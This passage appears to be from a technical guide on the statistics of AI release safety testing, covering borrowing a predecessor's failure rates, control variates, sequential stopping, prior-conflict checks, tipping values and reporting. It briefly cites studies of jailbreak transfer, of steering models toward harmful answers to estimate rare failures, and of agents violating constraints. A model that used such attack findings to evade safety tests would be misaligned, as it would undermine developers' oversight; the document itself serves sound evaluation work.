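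A slightly unsafe model is much harder to rule out because it behaves almost exactly like a safe one. Each clean item multiplies the odds that the model is slightly unsafe rather than safe by the ratio of the two models' chances of a clean result. If the unsafe model fails 0.2% of items and the safe one never fails, the ratio is 0.998, so each clean item lowers the odds by only 0.2%.

More testing of the predecessor would not help much either. Even if it had passed an unlimited number of items without a failure, the new model would still need to pass 1,471 to rule out a failure rate of 0.2%. Reducing the doubt about whether the predecessor's results are relevant helps more. If the chance that they are irrelevant is 10% instead of 50%, the new model needs to pass about 790.

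These tests are also sensitive to a single failure. If the model failed one of the 1,796 items, the probability that it is over the limit would rise from 5% to 33%.

The developer should therefore base the alternative on what could plausibly go wrong in training, which is usually a modest rise in the failure rate rather than a very large one. Without better information, giving each factor of ten in the failure rate equal probability is a defensible compromise. But a model with a failure rate right at the limit would still pass the resulting test of about 810 items 44% of the time. If that is unacceptable, the developer needs a larger test, whatever prior it uses.

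### Assuming the worst prior

The table shows how much can depend on a part of the prior that nobody can check. With conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, the assessor doesn't have to specify that part. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below 0.1%". Many priors are consistent with such a statement, and the calculation uses whichever gives the worst result.

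Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, extended the method to a new system that replaces an old one, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The assessor states a probability c that the new system is no worse than the old. If the old failure rate is known to be p, then

expected new failure rate ≤ 1 − (1 − p)c.

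If the old system fails 0.1% of the time and the assessor is 95% confident that the new one is no worse, the upper bound on the new system's expected failure rate is 5.1%. This bound assumes the worst in each case. If the new system is no worse, it fails at most 0.1% of the time. There is a 5% chance that it is worse, and then it might fail every time, since the assessor has not said how much worse it could be. The weighted average is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100%. Almost all of the bound comes from the second term, so knowing the old system's rate more precisely would change it very little.

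Testing the new system removes this extreme case quickly. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old rate is below 0.1% and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. The bound is 11.1% before any tests, about 0.5% after ten clean tests and 0.104% after 1,000. It never falls below 0.1%, even after 10,000, because the stated beliefs allow the old rate to be exactly 0.1% and the new system to be exactly as good, and clean tests can't rule this out.

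Littlewood and colleagues' remedy is to say more about how good the old system might be. If the assessor also believes there is a 50% chance that the old system has no faults, 10,000 clean tests lower the bound to 0.0037%. That belief may be reasonable for simple protection software, but it is hard to justify for a language model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When sampled randomly 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

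#### Why the old distribution is an optimistic prior

The assessor may have a whole distribution for the old system's failure rate, such as the Beta(1, 3000) above, rather than a single bound. Full pooling uses this distribution as the new system's prior. Littlewood and colleagues show that this is optimistic once the new system passes tests without failures, even if it is certainly no worse than the old one.

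Suppose, for example, that the old model's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, and that the new model is certain to be no worse. If the old rate was 0.01%, the new rate is the same, but if it was 1%, the new rate has improved to 0.1%.

If the new model completes 1,000 items without a failure, a developer who uses the old distribution as the prior will conclude that a failure rate of 1% is practically impossible and expect a rate of 0.010%. But the higher rate the new model could actually have is 0.1%, and a model with that rate would complete 1,000 items without a failure 37% of the time. The probability that the new model has that rate is still 29%, so the correct expected rate is 0.036%. The developer is too confident in the new model, even though it is better than the old distribution implies.

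After the improvement, the test will probably miss a fault that it would have caught before. Safety training could easily have this effect, for example by removing a model's common failures and leaving the rare ones.

The worst prior in Littlewood and colleagues' analysis has the same structure. It keeps the old distribution for low failure rates and moves all the probability of higher rates to one moderately bad rate, which is low enough that many tests without a failure would not rule it out. In one example, the old rate averages 0.1% and the new system is certainly no worse. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case expected rate is 0.050%, against 0.047% if the old distribution is used directly. After 100,000, the figures are 0.0026% and 0.0009%. Using the old distribution directly therefore understates the worst case only slightly after 1,000 tests, but by a factor of about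 three after 100,000.

#### When a claim of improvement helps

Salako and colleagues asked how much less testing a new version needs when an assessor is confident that it improves on the old one. The assessor also has some confidence that each version meets a design goal much stricter than the failure rate that the tests must demonstrate. In their main example, a self-driving car moves from one city to another, and the assessor is 90% sure that it meets its design goal in each. The company wants 95% confidence that the car causes at most one fatal accident per 100 million miles.

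Being 95% sure that the second city is no more dangerous reduced the number of miles required, but being 80% sure did not. Being 90% confident that the car meets its goal in each city already implies at least an 80% chance that it does so in both, so the weaker claim adds nothing. In general, the claim of improvement helped only if the assessor was more confident in it than in the design goal. In another example, about reactor software, it helped more when confidence in the goal was 70% than when it was 90%.

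With no evidence from the first city, the car would need 75.5 million clean miles in the second. With only a few clean miles from the first city, it would need even more. Between about 10 million and 1 billion old miles, additional old miles mostly reduced the number of new miles needed. Beyond about 1 billion, that number rose again, without limit.

The rise occurs because the worst prior can include a strange belief that if the old version is extremely good, the new one is just bad enough to miss its target. Every mile the old version drives without a failure makes it more likely that the old version is extremely good and therefore, under this belief, that the new one misses its target. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object, since experience would rarely support such a belief, but it is consistent with everything the assessor has stated. They advise checking whether the assessor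 has left out a belief that the evidence does support. For AI models, one such belief might be that a very safe predecessor makes a safe successor more likely.

#### How conservative the method is

This caution can require many more tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares an ordinary uniform prior with the worst prior that assigns the same probability to each of three intervals: failure rates up to 0.0001%, from there to 0.01%, and above 0.01%. The target was a 99% probability that the software would handle its next 46 uses without a failure, which is different from a limit on the failure rate. Reaching it took 4,602 failure-free tests with the uniform prior and 46,861 with the worst prior.

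Solving their equations for this case explains the tenfold difference. The worst prior puts 99.99% of its probability on a failure rate of about 0.024%. The uniform prior spreads almost the same probability over all rates from 0.01% to 100%, and a few clean tests eliminate most of them. The vague and slightly unsafe alternatives differ in the same way, but less extremely.

The gap shrinks when the software has some failures. With nine, the worst prior required about five times as many tests as the uniform prior. The gap also shrinks if the assessor can justify probabilities for more, narrower intervals, and with enough intervals the two methods agree.

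A developer can use the same idea to check a mixture prior. In the example with the 0.1% limit, the worst possible meaning of "irrelevant" is a failure rate exactly at the limit, because no other unsafe model is as likely to produce a clean result. With a 50% chance of "irrelevant", the test then needs 3,781 clean items, more than the 2,994 needed without borrowing. At 10%, it needs 1,410. Borrowing reduces the worst-case test size only if the chance of "irrelevant" is below about one third. The developer can choose a smaller test than the worst case requires, but if it is far smaller, the saving depends on an assumption about how unsafe models behave, which someone should be able to defend.

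### Measuring rare failures with fewer samples

Several methods from 2026 estimate rare failure rates directly, which reduces the need to borrow results from earlier models. Angell and colleagues steer a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This matched direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Reichherzer and colleagues compare two training checkpoints of a model, exaggerate the difference between them until failures become common, then extrapolate back. With about 1,000 labelled runs, they estimated rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, though they tested only one small model on short pieces of code. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues keep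 the original model but spend more of the sampling budget on partial answers that seem likely to end in failure, and they prove that the estimate is unbiased. Nazeri and colleagues compute a proven minimum for the failure rate, which can show that a model exceeds a limit but not that it stays within one. All four methods need access to the model's internals or its word probabilities, which the developer has but an outside evaluator may not. They also work on one prompt at a time, whereas a release test covers many. In Angell and colleagues' experiments, rewording a request about spreading xenophobia raised Llama's estimated rate of harmful answers from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. The developer therefore still needs a broad sample of prompts, because even a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another.

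## Using earlier results item by item instead

A commensurate prior treats the predecessor's failure rate as evidence about the new model's, so it misleads when the two rates differ. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine older models with their successors on the same 40 scenarios. The successor misbehaved less often in five pairs and more often in four. A developer who has kept the predecessor's result on each item can use them more modestly, to check whether the new model's sample of items happened to be easy or hard.

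### Correcting for easy and hard items

Suppose the developer picks 652 of the predecessor's 2,000 items at random and runs the new model on them. The new model fails 20, or 3.1%. The predecessor failed 17 of the same items, although 2% of 652 is only 13, so this sample is harder than the full set. The new model failed 9 of the 17 items that the predecessor failed, and 11 of the other 635. In the full set, these two groups make up 2% and 98% of the items, so the corrected estimate is

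0.02 × 9/17 + 0.98 × 11/635 = 2.8%.

Statisticians call the predecessor's results a control variate. The general formula is

estimate = ȳ − b(x̄ₙ − x̄_N),

where ȳ is the new model's failure rate on the n new items, x̄ₙ is the predecessor's rate on the same items, and x̄_N is its rate on all N old items. If b is fixed in advance, the correction averages out to zero over random samples, so it introduces no bias, however different the two models are. The best b is the covariance of the two models' results divided by the variance of the predecessor's, a standard result that *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) restates. For pass-or-fail results, this is the new model's failure rate on the items that the predecessor failed, minus its rate on the items that the predecessor passed. Here b is 0.53 − 0.02 = 0.51, and the formula again gives 2.8%.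 Estimating b from the same data adds a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.

The variance follows from splitting the estimate into two parts: the average of y − bx over the n new items, and b times the predecessor's average over all N. Let σ² be the variance of a single result of the new model, and r the correlation between the two models' results on the same items. With the best b, y − bx has variance (1 − r²)σ² and is uncorrelated with x, while bx has variance r²σ². The two variances therefore add up:

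variance = σ²[(1 − r²)/n + r²/N].

The second term is there because the 2,000 old items are only a sample of the requests the model could face. To match the full test, the bracket has to equal 1/784. If r is 0.5, then 0.75/n = 1/784 − 0.25/2,000, so n is 652.

| Correlation r | Share of the predecessor's failures that the new model repeats, if both fail 2% | New items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 784 |
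| 0.3 | 31% | 740 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 652 |
| 0.7 | 71% | 495 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 219 |

With a prior that sets τ at 0.5, the evaluation needs only 599 items. The control variate allows the same size if r is about 0.58. But with that prior, a model at the 4% limit passes 13% of the time. With the control variate, such a model passes about 5% of the time, and a model unchanged at 2% still passes 88% of the time. If the prior also had to keep false passes to 5%, it would not reduce the number of items needed.

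Kopp-Schneider and colleagues proved that old results can't improve a test at a fixed error rate when the new result is a single number, such as a count of failures. The control variate doesn't contradict this proof because it also uses which items the new model failed, and the old results show how hard those items are.

Overestimating r is also much less dangerous than underestimating τ. If r were actually zero, the 652 items would give an interval of length 1.10 instead of 1. A safe model would be somewhat less likely to pass, but the false-pass rate would not rise as long as the developer calculates the standard error from the new results.

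A simpler method is to add the average difference between the models on the shared items to the predecessor's overall rate, which sets b to 1. If the two failure rates are equal, this doesn't improve precision when r is 0.5 and reduces it when r is lower.

The plain difference is the right quantity when the release rule is "no worse than the predecessor" instead of a fixed limit. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing such differences item by item wherever practicable, because models tend to find the same questions hard. If two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example prints a reduction of one third, but the formula above it gives one half.)

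### Choosing the items

The items given to the new model have to be a random subset of the old ones. If the developer picks the items that seem most interesting, the new model's result on them doesn't represent the full set.

Items can be selected with unequal probabilities if the developer knows each item's selection probability and corrects for it, and this can reduce the number of items needed even further. Since the predecessor's failures are the most informative items, the developer could run the new model on all 40 of them and on a random sample of the other 1,960, then weight the two groups by 2% and 98% as before. If r is 0.5, this design needs about 514 items instead of 652 to reach the target precision.

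Those 40 items are also the ones the developer is most likely to have used in training, which would make the estimate too low. The developer then has to run both models on fresh items. This is worthwhile only if the predecessor is much cheaper to run, because it should be run on many more items than the new model.

Features of the prompts, such as their topic, can also serve as control variates. *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for repeated evaluations of successive model versions, using the average of each feature in a large historical data set as the reference. New items from the same source can then be used without results from the old model, although a topic will usually predict failures less well than an earlier model's result on the same item.

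### How large the correlation is

Even two runs of the same model may have a low r, because the model's answers are partly random. If every item had the same 2% chance of failure, r between the two runs would be zero. If 80 of the 2,000 items each failed half the time and the rest never failed, r would be 0.49. Averaging many runs of the predecessor on each item would raise r from 0.49 to 0.70 and reduce the new test from 652 items to 495, which is worthwhile because the old model is cheap to run.

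Different failure rates also limit r. If the predecessor fails 2% of items and the new model fails 4%, r can't exceed 0.70, even if the new model fails every item the predecessor failed. A predecessor with no failures provides no correction, so the method doesn't help with the rarest failures.

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular evaluations. These are mainly capability tests, where failures are common. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, found correlations above 0.9 between several current models, but only 0.07 between GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The last figure is low because the test's creators had removed the questions that these two models and a third all answered correctly. Safety tests often contain items chosen because earlier models failed them, which can distort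 correlations in the same way.

The most useful safety data come from *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on about 6,000 prompts. The models' rates of harmful responses ranged from 1.5% to 6.2%. Of the 509 prompts that produced a harmful response from at least one model, 159 did so for exactly one and 18 for all seven. These counts and the total of 1,535 harmful responses imply an average r of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, so 0.5 is a reasonable planning value at low failure rates, although these models are not successive releases from one developer.

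Successive releases may share more weaknesses if they come from the same base model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models and measured how often each failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The failure rates of two copies of one base model, differing only in the order of their later training examples, had a correlation of 0.98. Repeating the initial training on the same data lowered it to 0.81. These figures are corrected for randomness in the answers, so r for single answers would be lower. The models in each pair also had the same safety training, which a developer would normally change between releases.

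Prompts tuned to break one model carry over to others much less well. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks that drew harmful content from one generation of Google's Gemma models worked on another. If both models fail on 2% of items, a repeat rate of 7.9% corresponds to an r of 0.06, which would save about two items out of 784.

If two earlier models were tested on the same items, a developer can calculate their r in minutes. That r is a better guide to the next release than any published value.

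### What history has contributed in experiments

Published experiments on language models mostly concern capabilities, and they use earlier results in different ways. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) comes closest to a control variate. It uses an automatic grader's scores to reduce the number of human judgements needed to compare two models by 10% to 20%, with negligible bias. The reduction in the running example is about the same, at 17%.

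Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, got a much larger gain by using many more earlier results. They took results for about 4,400 models from a public leaderboard, sorted them by release date, and used the older half to predict which questions each newer model would answer correctly. The method then chooses informative questions and corrects the predictions with the new model's actual answers, so poor predictions widen the interval but don't bias the estimate. On one capability test, 1,500 questions chosen this way gave the same precision as about 7,500 chosen at random. The 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, with no systematic decline for later models.

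For a release test, a developer has only a handful of earlier models to draw on, not 2,200. The intervals also cover only the score on a fixed set of questions, whereas a release decision depends on how the model responds to requests outside the test.

The correction is essential when the new model is better than its predecessors. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) fitted several prediction methods only to weaker models, then tested them on the top 30% of models. Every method without such a correction did worse than averaging scores on a random sample of questions.

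Hariri and colleagues made no such correction in the simulation described earlier, in which 16 old runs per question first improved the rankings and then made them worse. Their method in effect pools the two versions' results on each question, giving the old ones full weight. The simulated update also redrew each question's success probability, so a question that was hard for the old version was not especially hard for the new one. The old data could therefore help only by indicating the model's overall level of performance. The harm is unsurprising under these conditions, and the simulation does not show how well the method would work for real models that find the same questions difficult.

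Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predicted whole benchmark scores instead of single answers. For each of 27 new models, they fitted their predictor, BenchPress, only to models released earlier, then gave it a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this fall is automatic, because the scores it was given count as having no error. They conclude that a few scores from the new model improve the predictions more than additional historical models do. These are capability scores, and even a 2.6-point error is larger than the difference between 2% and 4%.

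*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) gets its prior by asking Claude to estimate an AI system's accuracy on a capability benchmark from the system's name, a few public facts and some sample questions. The estimate was about as accurate as one computed from four of the system's own graded answers on one set of benchmarks, and from eight on another. Two priors based only on past scores from other benchmarks were equivalent to zero graded answers.

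In simulation, the benefit had almost disappeared after about seven answers, even when the starting value was the system's true accuracy, partly because the method gives that value the weight of only four answers. The result suggests that general knowledge about a model will hardly shorten a test of several hundred items, but it doesn't show how much a predecessor's results on the same test would help.

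### Stopping when the result is clear

Sequential testing needs fewer items, even without results from earlier models. The developer checks the results as they come in and stops once they are clear. Checking an ordinary test repeatedly would raise the false-pass rate, so the stopping rule has to account for every check.

A classical rule, the sequential probability ratio test, keeps a running score of how much better a 2% failure rate explains the results than a 4% rate. The score starts at 1. Each clean item multiplies it by 0.98/0.96, or about 1.02, and each failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.04, or one half. For a false-pass rate of about 5% and an 88% chance of passing a model at 2%, the rule is:

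- pass the model when the score reaches 0.88/0.05 = 17.6
- fail it when the score drops to 0.12/0.95 = 0.126.

A model passes the test after 140 items without a failure, and each failure adds about 35 items to the number required. It fails the test if it fails four of the first 38 items. A model with a 2% failure rate needs fewer than 400 items on average, and one with a 4% failure rate needs fewer than 300. A test of fixed size with the same two error rates needs about 600. The 784 items in the running example are for a different purpose, which is to get an interval of length 1. Models with failure rates between 2% and 4% tend to take longest, so the developer should also set a maximum size and decide in advance what happens when the test reaches it.

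Stopping a test early makes the estimated failure rate less precise. It also requires the items to come in random order, because otherwise a run of easy ones could let the model pass. Early stopping saves less if the developer runs hundreds of agent tasks in parallel, because many will have finished before anyone can stop them.

A sequential method can also choose what to run next. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated how many prompts had a success rate above a chosen threshold by repeatedly running the prompts whose results were still most uncertain. On two capability tests for agents, this took 43% to 44% fewer runs than spreading the runs evenly across prompts. On JailbreakBench, a safety test with 100 harmful prompts, it made little difference because the model refused nearly all of them. The same is likely to be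 true of release tests with low failure rates.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) combines the two ideas in this section by using earlier models' results both to predict the new model's answer to each question and to choose the next question. Its intervals remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. Inaccurate predictions make the intervals shrink more slowly, so the method saves fewer questions when the earlier model fails on different items from the new one.

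## Analysing and reporting the result

A developer who chooses the prior after seeing the new results can turn a fail into a pass. Suppose the plan is 599 items with τ at 0.5, and the new model fails 21 of them, or 3.5%. The verdict is a fail, but with τ at 0.3 it would be a pass. If the developer made this switch whenever it helped, a model exactly at the 4% limit would pass 31% of the time instead of 12%.

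### What to fix before the test

The developer should write down five things, with a date, before running the first new item:

- the prior, meaning which predecessor it uses, its centre and τ
- the limit
- the pass rule
- the item set, the grader and the sampling settings
- what happens if the new results disagree with the prior.

Kaur asks AI developers for a similar public record of the harm categories, the failure rates the test should detect, the sampling and the decision criteria.

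The pass rule is clearest when stated as a number of failures. Once the prior and the number of items are fixed, "at least 95% probability of being below 4%" means that the model passes with 18 failures or fewer if the developer calculates the information from the observed failure rate, or 17 or fewer if the developer uses the fixed value of 0.0196 per item. By exact calculation, a model with a true failure rate of 4% passes 12% of the time under the first rule and 8% under the second. The developer should choose between the rules before seeing the number of failures.

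Fixing the choice of predecessor is harder, because the developer already knows how its old models scored. The FDA draft suggests settling the details of borrowing while blinded to the old results, which is rarely possible here. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* (Chiam, König and Posch, 2026) describes a case where three old trials have control response rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, and the planners drop the last one, perhaps because it is old or defined its outcome a little differently. The average control rate falls from 20% to 17.5%, which makes the new treatment look better. This bias arises even if the old and new patients are fully comparable, and later checks of compatibility can't remove it.

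Instead of blinding, the developer can adopt a standing rule, such as "the prior always uses the latest flagship model", before that model has taken the test. It can set τ for the next release at the same time.

### The disagreement check

The usual check compares the new result with what the prior predicted. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) describes a version that Evans and Moshonov developed in 2006 from earlier work by Box, and the FDA draft takes its definition of conflict from them. With normal distributions, the check is a single number:

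z = (new log-odds − prior mean) / √(ξ² + variance of the new measurement).

A value beyond about 2 in either direction counts as a conflict.

With τ at 0.5 and 599 items, the two variances are 0.276 and 0.085, so the standard deviation of the prediction is 0.60. A rise from 2% to the 4% limit is 0.71 in log-odds, or 1.2 standard deviations. The check would not flag this doubling of the failure rate, because a τ of 0.5 already allows for changes of this size. To reach 1.96 standard deviations, the new model would have to fail 38 items, or 6.3%, and a model at the limit would do that less than one time in a hundred.

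The check also can't prevent a false pass in this test. A model passes with at most 18 failures and the alarm starts at 38, so any result that sets it off is already a fail.

Leaving τ out of the formula gives a stricter check, which tests whether the two models differ at all. The alarm then starts at 23 failures. A model at the limit triggers the alarm about three times in five, but a model with 23 failures also fails the evaluation.

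Both versions treat the models as comparable until the data show otherwise. *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* instead uses an equivalence test, in which comparability has to be proven. This helps little in a release test. Suppose the developer may borrow only after showing, with a 5% error rate, that the new model's log-odds are less than 0.71 above the old one's. To qualify, the new model could fail at most 14 items, and with so few failures it would pass without borrowing. Equivalence is harder to prove than safety because the old result adds its own uncertainty to the comparison.

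Very small tests need a calculation from the counts instead of the normal formula. If a model fails three of six items and τ is 0.2, the normal formula puts the result only 1.3 standard deviations from the prediction, but a model with a 2% failure rate would fail three or more of six items about once in 6,500 tests.

Another option is to reduce the weight of the old results gradually as the disagreement grows. Wang, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing*, mix two posteriors, one that uses the old results and one that ignores them. The planner sets a maximum weight for the first, and the method multiplies the odds of that weight by exp(−z²/2). This makes the maximum amount of borrowing easy to state in advance. However, the weight still falls only modestly near the limit. With this section's prior and a maximum weight of 50%, a measured failure rate of 4% would lower the weight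 only to 33%.

A more useful trigger is a verdict that depends on the prior. Without borrowing, the model passes with 16 failures or fewer, so the prior decides the outcome only at 17 or 18 failures. In those two cases, the plan can require the developer to run the 185 items that borrowing had saved and judge all 784 without the prior. A model at the limit would then pass about 7% of the time instead of 12%. A model whose failure rate is still 2% would need the extra items in only about one test in sixteen.

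### Changing the weights after seeing data

Whitehead and colleagues accept that a planner may want to adjust the prior to reflect the observed similarity, for instance by using the Hellinger distance to update the discrepancy weights.

Borrowing less than planned from the earlier model's results can easily leave an evaluation without a verdict. With the planned prior, the sample-size rule guarantees one of two conclusions, here that the failure rate is below 4% (with 95% probability) or above 2% (with 80% probability). With τ at 0.5, the formula gives a sample size of 434 items. Suppose the model fails 11 of them. With the planned prior, the probability that its failure rate is below 4% is 97%, so it passes. If the developer no longer trusts the predecessor as a guide and drops the prior, that probability is 92%, and the probability that the rate is above 2% is 76%. Both fall short of the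 required levels, so the developer has to run more items.

Their other concern, the bias from borrowing more from earlier models, is the problem in the opening example. It is the more dangerous of the two because it leads to a release rather than a longer test.

Zheng and colleagues suggest changing the weights at interim analyses, and *Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing* (2026) shows a disciplined way to do it. The planner specifies the prior for each stage before seeing that stage's data, and earlier results from the new trial affect that prior only through the weights on the historical studies. The FDA draft also calls for written success criteria for every interim look. According to the draft, an early look makes the conclusions more sensitive to the prior because there are few new data at that point.

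The safest rule for a release test is that the developer may widen the prior after an interim look but never narrow it. When the predecessor did well, a wider prior makes passing harder, so widening it can't raise the false-pass rate of a test of fixed size. The developer should set aside up to 185 extra items to restore the planned precision, and should simulate the whole procedure if it will use the interim result to decide whether to run them.

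### One result worked through

Suppose the new model fails 17 of the 599 items, or 2.8%. The log-odds of failure are −3.53, and the information in the observed data is 599 × 0.0284 × 0.9716 = 16.5. The planned value was 11.7, based on an assumed failure rate of 2%.

The prior with τ at 0.5 has a mean of −3.89 and a precision of 3.6. The posterior precision is therefore 20.1, which makes the standard deviation 0.223, and the posterior mean is

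(3.63 × −3.89 + 16.52 × −3.53) / 20.15 = −3.60.

The upper 95% bound lies 1.645 standard deviations higher, at −3.23.

| | Estimated failure rate | Upper 95% bound | Probability of being below 4% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With borrowing, τ = 0.5 | 2.7% | 3.8% | 97% | Pass |
| Without borrowing | 2.8% | 4.2% | 93% | Fail |

The estimates hardly differ, and the disagreement check gives a z of only 0.6, but the verdict still depends on the predecessor's results. Under the rule for such cases, the developer would run 185 more items and pass the model if it failed no more than five of them. A model with a true failure rate of 2% would pass 83% of the time, and one with a rate of 4% would pass about 25% of the time.

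#### The tipping value

How much similarity does the pass require? The new result is 0.355 below the limit in log-odds and the predecessor's is 0.714 below it. The verdict changes at the prior precision P₀ for which

(0.714P₀ + 0.355 × 16.52) / √(P₀ + 16.52) = 1.645.

The solution is P₀ = 1.585, or 81 borrowed items, which gives a prior variance of 0.631. Subtracting the sampling variance of 0.0255 leaves a τ² of 0.605, so the tipping value of τ is about 0.78. The model passes if τ is below this value and fails if it is above.

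A τ of 0.78 means that the odds of failure stay within a factor of 4.6 in 19 releases out of 20. This is a fairly modest claim, but it is uncertain. The violent-crime series used earlier gave an estimate for τ of 0.50, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.44. The self-harm series gave 1.19, and the model would fail if that value were used.

The developer can work out the tipping value for every possible count before the test:

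| Failures in 599 items | Observed rate | The model passes if τ is below | Change in the odds that this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.7% | any value | any |
| 17 | 2.8% | 0.78 | 4.6 times |
| 18 | 3.0% | 0.53 | 2.8 times |
| 20 | 3.3% | 0.35 | 2.0 times |
| 24 | 4.0% | 0.21 | 1.5 times |

(These figures use the normal approximation. An exact test without borrowing would allow only 15 failures.)

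With 18 failures, the model passes at the planned τ of 0.5 but would fail at 0.55, and no developer knows τ that precisely. The last row shows the risk of a small τ, since a developer who insisted on 0.2 could pass a model that had just failed 4% of its items.

The idea comes from *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* (Best, Price and colleagues, 2021), which reanalysed an asthma trial with 551 adults and only 25 adolescents. The drug appeared to reduce attacks by 33% in the adolescents, but the interval was far too wide to show a benefit. Best and colleagues found the smallest prior weight on the adult results that would give a 97.5% probability of benefit in the adolescents. They then asked whether it was scientifically credible to believe that strongly that the two groups respond similarly.

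Wang and colleagues redesigned the trial for 221 adolescents and supposed that it produced the same estimate. The drug would miss the standard for effectiveness without borrowing from the adult data, but with borrowing the probability of benefit was 97.6%, just above the required 97.5%. The plan had set the maximum weight of the adult data at 0.649, and a weight below about 0.626 would have reversed this result. Someone who read only that the trial had succeeded would not know how narrow the margin was.

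*Efficient Prior Sensitivity and Tipping-point Analysis for Medical Research* (2025) defines the tipping point as the first value on a prespecified grid at which the result meets the criterion, so the reported value depends on the grid's spacing. A developer with 17 failures who started at no borrowing and moved down in steps of 0.1 would report 0.7. With a single normal prior, the developer could just as easily solve the equation and get 0.78.

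### What to report

Public reports on AI models often omit basic counts. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. Even that result, from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, is hard to interpret. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. Because the card counts only prompts, readers can't work out how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a figure closer to what users would experience.

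A report on a release test that borrows should contain at least the following.

| What to report | In the example |
|---|---|
| Failures and items for each model, and what counts as an item | 40 of 2,000 for the predecessor and 17 of 599 for the new model, with one response per prompt |
| Borrowed items | 185 as planned, or 132 at the observed failure rate |
| Result with borrowing | 2.7%, upper bound 3.8%, pass |
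| Result without borrowing | 2.8%, upper bound 4.2%, fail |
| False-pass rate at the limit | 12% for the planned rule, before any extension |
| Tipping value | τ = 0.78 |
| Who set τ, when, and on what evidence | A named person, a date before the test, and the past changes behind the 0.5 |

The number of borrowed items falls from 185 to 132 because each new item carried more information than planned. The FDA draft also recommends that the final report assess any conflict between the prior and the data, and include the code for the main analyses. If the items come in families of related prompts, the report should give the correlation within families, since all the other figures depend on it.

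The last row of the table is the easiest to leave out, and an outside reader can't reconstruct it from the data. If the person who set τ also had a release date to meet, the release committee should know that when it reads the tipping value.
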